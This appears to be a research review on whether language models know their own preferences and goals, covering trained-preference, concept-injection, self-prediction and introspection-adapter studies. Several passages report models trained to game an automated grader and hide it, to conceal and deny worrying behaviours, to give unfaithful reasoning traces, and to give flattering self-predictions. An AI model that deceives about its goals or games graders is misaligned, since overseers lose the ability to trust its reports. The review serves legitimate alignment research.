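A model can describe itself correctly without knowing much about itself. Suppose someone asks the booking system how often it gives in when a customer wrongly insists that a flight leaves at noon. It may answer "sometimes" because its training text describes AI assistants as sometimes giving in. That answer is right if the system is typical, but the system would give the same answer if it weren't. Or it may base its answer on the current conversation, in which it has just given in twice, but any reader of the conversation could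 draw the same conclusion.

Models also learn stock descriptions of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model only because it was trained to say so. Lindsey counts a self-description as grounded only if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description.

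Language models sometimes appear to introspect when they have no advantage over an outsider with the same evidence. A model's temperature setting controls how random its output is, and models can sometimes tell whether theirs is high or low. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a finding by Song and colleagues that a different model can infer the temperature from the same text, and that self-reflection gives the first model no advantage. A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what influenced its answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

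So a good test asks about something that general knowledge can't predict, and keeps the model's earlier behaviour out of its sight.

### Macbeth's taste in flats

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, met both requirements by giving models random preferences. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats that differed in five respects, including floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The right choice was the option with the higher score

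$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the character's weight for one respect and $x_i$ is the option's value in that respect, put on a common scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −60 for floor area, and two flats are alike in everything else. If the first has scaled values of 0.9 for height and 0.7 for area, these add 72 − 42 = 30 to its score. If the second has 0.5 and 0.2, they add 40 − 12 = 28, so Macbeth prefers the first. The models saw 50 choices like this for each character but did not see the weights.

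Plunkett and colleagues then estimated the weights that best explained each trained model's choices between new options. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each factor. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Reports from the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. General knowledge didn't help the models guess the weights, since a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

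The reports improved with practice. After the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation found in comparable tests of people is about 0.80.

The practice also helped with characters whose preferences the models hadn't been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because these preferences weren't random, so a model could use common sense both to choose Valjean's cereal and to say what mattered in the choice.

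The trained weights are the closest thing to goals that models report on in these experiments. They guide the model's choices and last from one conversation to the next. But they apply only when the model is prompted to be Macbeth, so they are more like a part an actor has learned than a standing goal.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on the choices may also have disposed the models to state matching weights without introspecting when they answer.

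### Whether choosing and reporting share their machinery

If a report is grounded, the process that produces it should have something in common with the process that produces the choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this inside Qwen3-32B, a model whose parameters are public. They trained it on characters' choices as before and tested it at two points:

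| Training steps | Choices match the intended weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model eventually learned to report its weights without being trained to do so. Earlier, it acted on its characters' preferences well but described them badly. A model that acts on a preference may therefore not be able to describe that preference.

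These figures come from a model that answered immediately. In a single run where it could reason first, its reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout training. Reasoning may have let it work out preferences that it couldn't report immediately, perhaps by going through hypothetical choices and checking which options it favored.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the reports may have improved because the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier by the later point. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this information has to be available before the layers that put things into words. They tested this in a smaller model with 40 layers, whose reports were bad when they trained every layer but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

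They also compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of its newly trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were on a scale where 1 means the same parts contribute in the same proportions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

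As a further check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and gave the model the other task. Models that reported inaccurately needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as models that reported accurately to recover the same share of their normal behaviour.

This is good evidence that some accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe, but the scores can't yet be used as a lie detector. All the accurate models were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some of the difference in scores may come from the extra training rather than from accuracy. The scores also overlapped, so a low score is weak evidence about any one model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unconnected with its choices.

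### Models forecasting themselves

People who question a model about itself usually want to know what it will do, and no experimenter has set that behaviour at random. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, therefore treated self-knowledge as a model's ability to predict its own behaviour. They gave nine tests to nine models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning. The tests covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking a company's rules and gaming a grader.

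In one test, a model answers a question correctly and the user insists that a different answer is right. The researchers record how often the model gives in, separately for each academic subject, and ask it to predict these rates. If it gives in more about law than about geometry, a model that knows itself should predict a higher rate for law. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. These are the averages over all the models and tests that they could score:

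| Where the prediction comes from | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its record in other parts of the test | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
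| The average of what other models predicted about *themselves* from those questions | 0.35 |
| The average of how other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The average of other models' self-descriptions thus predicted a model's behaviour better than its own self-description did (0.35 versus 0.24). This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because averaging several answers cancels out some of their errors. The question about AI agents in general avoids this problem because the same model answers it from the same information, and those answers were at least as accurate as the model's answers about itself. A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with correlations of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for itself.

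On the test of factual knowledge, the models had almost nothing distinctive to know about themselves, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. But in a test where the model played an airline's agent and customers pressed it to break the rules, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Predictions from the test material still had a correlation of only 0.11, partly because the model saw just the opening of each conversation and had to guess how the rest would go.

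Asking a model about itself did make its answers more flattering. Given only a description of a harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. In a test of whether they would misuse a forbidden tool under pressure, all of them said they never would.

Blandfort and Pawar measured habits rather than goals. Someone who knows that she wants to be healthy may misjudge how often she eats biscuits, and a model could likewise know its goal and misjudge how often it acts against it. But if a model can't distinguish its own habits from those of AI assistants in general, there is some reason to doubt its account of the goals behind them too.

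Further training can teach models to predict features of their next answer, such as its second word. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on this kind of task from 46% to 74%, but hardly improved the model's predictions of its broader habits, where the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a model can predict its next answer by running through the process that produces it, but no single run contains a record of how often it does something across hundreds of conversations. Training a model on its own record also changed its behaviour, so its self-descriptions afterwards partly described how it behaved before the training.

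### Planted thoughts

Lindsey's own experiments concern temporary states. Lindsey records a model's internal activity in response to a word such as "constellations" and subtracts its average activity for other words. Lindsey then adds the difference to the model's activity while asking the model whether it notices an injected thought.

At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it had written the word for the concept, and also identified the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

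Another of these experiments comes closer to Anscombe's question "Why?". Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer seems to have depended on its earlier state, not just the text. But the experiment tested only an intention to say one word, and the planted concept could make the model's answer wrong.

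Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think such results show less than they seem to. They argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions:

- **Privileged access:** the model can't get the answer from its input alone.
- **Second-order computation:** the model represents something *about* its own representations and doesn't merely use them.

Singh and colleagues found that an earlier type of experiment fails the first condition. In it, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the internal activity they produced in a model, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. A simple classifier could predict the group at least as well from the words of the sentences, without using any of the later activity. When Singh and colleagues made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more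 common group.

Lindsey's injections meet the first condition, since nothing in the text reveals them. Singh and colleagues doubt that they meet the second, because the model may notice only that something is odd. They added trials that injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that could detect injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

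They couldn't run this test on Lindsey's version of Claude, which also had to identify the injected concept. An alarm for anything unusual wouldn't be enough to identify it. But injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to talk about it, so the alarm and this tendency together might be enough.

Even finding where a change occurred may be easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. Early in the model's training, a simple classifier that read its internal activity was right 98% of the time, while the model was guessing. By the end of training, the model was right 90% of the time. But even before training, when the model's parameters were random, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A strong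 enough disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model could learn to detect it without having access to anything else about itself.

Even if models succeeded every time, this would settle little about whether they know their own goals. People can notice a tune running through their head without knowing why they chose their career.

### Teaching models to confess

Developers might be able to train a model to report what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known quirks, such as introducing errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its quirk. They hope the same adapter will work on a model whose quirks nobody knows.

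To some extent, an adapter can get a model to describe its own behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues tested this on 56 models that other researchers had trained to have a worrying behaviour and to deny it. An AI investigator that could use the adapter, and had ten guesses about each model, identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Very small adapters also worked fairly well, which suggests that the models already contained the information and needed little extra training to express it. But adapters often produce false reports. A model given an adapter tends to report the behaviours the adapter learned to describe, even if the model doesn't have them.

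In one test case, researchers had trained a model to exploit an automated grader's biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model had 52 separate behaviours that served this purpose. Its answers disclosed two of them without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that the model had never directly learned. But none of its answers to 100 questions disclosed the goal of getting high scores from the grader.

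The booking system would be in a similar position if it could report that it recommends non-refundable fares but not that it does so to avoid cancellations. But the result doesn't show that the model was unaware of its goal. Its training had discouraged it from disclosing the goal, and the adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model, not the purpose behind dozens of behaviours. The model may also have had no single goal to report. Its 52 behaviours may have been partly a collection of habits, even if the researchers who instilled them had one purpose in mind.

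*Spilling the Beans (2025)* takes up the same problem of teaching models to report hidden objectives.

### Whether larger models know themselves better

If step 4 of the original argument is right that enough intelligence brings self-understanding, we might expect more capable models to know themselves better.

Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that larger models describe themselves better. They compared Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with six smaller models on four of their tests. The larger models' self-descriptions were better by 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. When reasoning helped a model predict its own behavior, it also helped the model predict that of AI agents in general, so the benefit seems to have come from a better understanding of the questions.

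In Lindsey's experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best overall. Among the other models, success at detecting injected thoughts was not closely related to capability. Models that had only learned to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, showed no net ability to detect them.

The experiments with trained preferences are more favourable to step 4. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of five sizes. All of them learned to choose about equally well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. Two of the middle-sized models did worse than chance at this, tending to report the opposite of what guided their choices, and nobody knows why.

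Shenoy and colleagues found that larger size helped only when combined with training. With an adapter, the smallest of three Qwen3 models described its quirks correctly 38% of the time and the largest 77%. Without one, each did so less than 10% of the time. Greater capability may therefore make self-knowledge easier to bring out, but not make it appear without training.

### What would carry over to an AGI

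These scores probably won't apply to an AGI. They come from models that fall short of AGI, some already well behind the best available, and many concern preferences that researchers invented. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that models can have privileged access to their own states for certain tasks, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable. An AGI might have much more such access than current models do.

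The gap between having a preference and being able to report it is more likely to carry over to AGI. Qwen3-32B first had to learn its characters' preferences, and it took thousands more examples before it stored them where it could describe them. An AGI that acquires its goals through similar training could, like people, be able to report some of its goals but not others.

An AGI could learn its goals by studying a record of its own behavior, as the booking system might. Models in Blandfort and Pawar's tests were better at predicting what they would do after seeing their past behavior, although another model made better use of the same record. Even an AGI that read its record extremely well would have to act on a goal for a while, or test itself, before it could learn what the goal was.

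Plunkett and colleagues knew Macbeth's weights, so they could show the models correct answers. Developers who want to train an AGI to report its goals won't have correct answers for goals that arise by accident. They would have to train it on planted goals and hope that it also learns to report the others honestly. Shenoy and colleagues found that honesty about planted behaviours spread only partly. An adapter brought out a planted behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when the behaviour was new to the model, but in 8% to 10% when the model already had the behaviour before they trained the adapter.

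Developers could still check a model's account of a goal by changing the goal and seeing whether the account changes, as Lindsey's idea of grounding suggests. The versions of o3 from early and late in training would suit this test, since the late version followed its grader's wishes much more closely. If both versions described their goals the same way, at least one would be wrong or hiding something. If only the late version said that it tried to please graders, general knowledge of AI assistants would be a poor explanation for the difference, because both versions presumably had plenty of that knowledge.
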